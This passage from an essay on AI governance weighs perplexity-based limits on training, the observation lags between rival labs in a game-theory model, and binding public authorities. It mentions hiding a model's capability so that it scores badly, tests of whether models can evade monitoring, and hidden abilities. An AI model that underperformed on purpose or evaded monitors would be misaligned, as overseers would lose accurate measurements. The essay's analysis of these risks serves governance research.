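Labs' scores are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and a limit of 0.69 would stop only the second. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy. Without the adjustment, the rule would have restricted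 Anthropic first, so a rival might suspect each company of favouring the measure that suited it. That suspicion matters less here than it would for a risk estimate, because anyone with the models and a shared text could check the arithmetic.

A lab could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the lab's training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues also worry that labs would keep discovering better methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if a lab then broke the limit or someone stole the methods.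 They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would prefer it with restrictions on research into such methods.

Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of computing power used for different kinds of work. Together, these measures would be harder to game than loss alone, but labs would have more definitions to argue about. The earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace depended on such a definition.

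These measures track what a model can do or how fast a lab is moving, but someone still has to decide how much danger a given score implies. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Two labs could agree on a model's score while one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 30%.

### How late can a rival find out?

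A shared limit also works only if labs notice quickly when one of them breaks it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can avoid all danger by advancing at speed g, but each sees the other's progress only after a lag, when the other deploys its model.

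A firm that cheats can race unseen for the length of the lag. With g = 1/2 and a lag of six months, it would gain a lead worth three months of work at top speed before its rival responded by racing too. Whether this pays depends on the danger. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is constant once a firm is ahead of safety, the firms can't sustain pacing when the yearly hazard is below

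(1 − g)(α − β),

which is the extra profit growth they would get by both racing. They can sustain it with any lag if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Between these values, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough.

For an illustration, take g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and a discount rate of 15% a year. A year at top speed then raises a firm's profits by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about a third. The paper's formulas give:

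| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, even with immediate observation |
| 6% | About 6 months |
| 10% | 2.4 years |
| 15% | 5 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, each lag would be a tenth as long, so the six months would become about 18 days. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models took 113 days. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

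In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, seeing a rival's capability often made a disaster more likely. The teams in that model chose their safety level once, so they could not reward a rival for slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other throughout the race. Racing is still an equilibrium at every observation lag in this part of their analysis, so faster observation makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

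The firms in the model also agree about the hazard. If one real lab put it at 10% a year and another at 4%, the second would race no matter how closely its rival watched it. Labs that can observe each other's actions don't have to take them on trust, but each would still need to know that the other considered the danger large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

### Letting a public authority decide

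A public authority could remove that requirement by binding every lab to one decision, as Gan's common rule does. A lab that wasn't worried would have to comply even if it disagreed. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

But an authority with only its own estimate would be like a single lab deciding for everyone, which wrongly approves the harmful launch 16% of the time in the five-lab model. To do better, it would need the labs' evidence, including results for unreleased models. Unlike a competitor, it could demand original records and punish labs that supply false ones. It would also need people who can interpret the records, most of whom work for the labs.

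Legal power does not guarantee good information. Boeing needed US Federal Aviation Administration approval for its 737 MAX, and admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the aircraft's flight-control software. By then, two crashes had killed 346 people. An AI authority would similarly depend on developers for information, so it would still need outside testers, protected whistleblowers and records that a lab can't secretly change.

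An authority could use several of the methods above more easily than the labs could. It could poll a lab's staff without letting executives choose the respondents, run the same test on every company's models, and receive warnings that rivals might hesitate to share with each other because of antitrust law. It could also score labs' forecasts of frequent, minor incidents and penalize inaccurate ones heavily enough to matter, but it would be no better than anyone else at scoring a forecast of extinction.

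Even with honest estimates from the labs, an authority would still have to judge how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical or economic progress, and whether labs outside its jurisdiction would stop too. If they would not, its decision would bind only some of the labs able to take the step.
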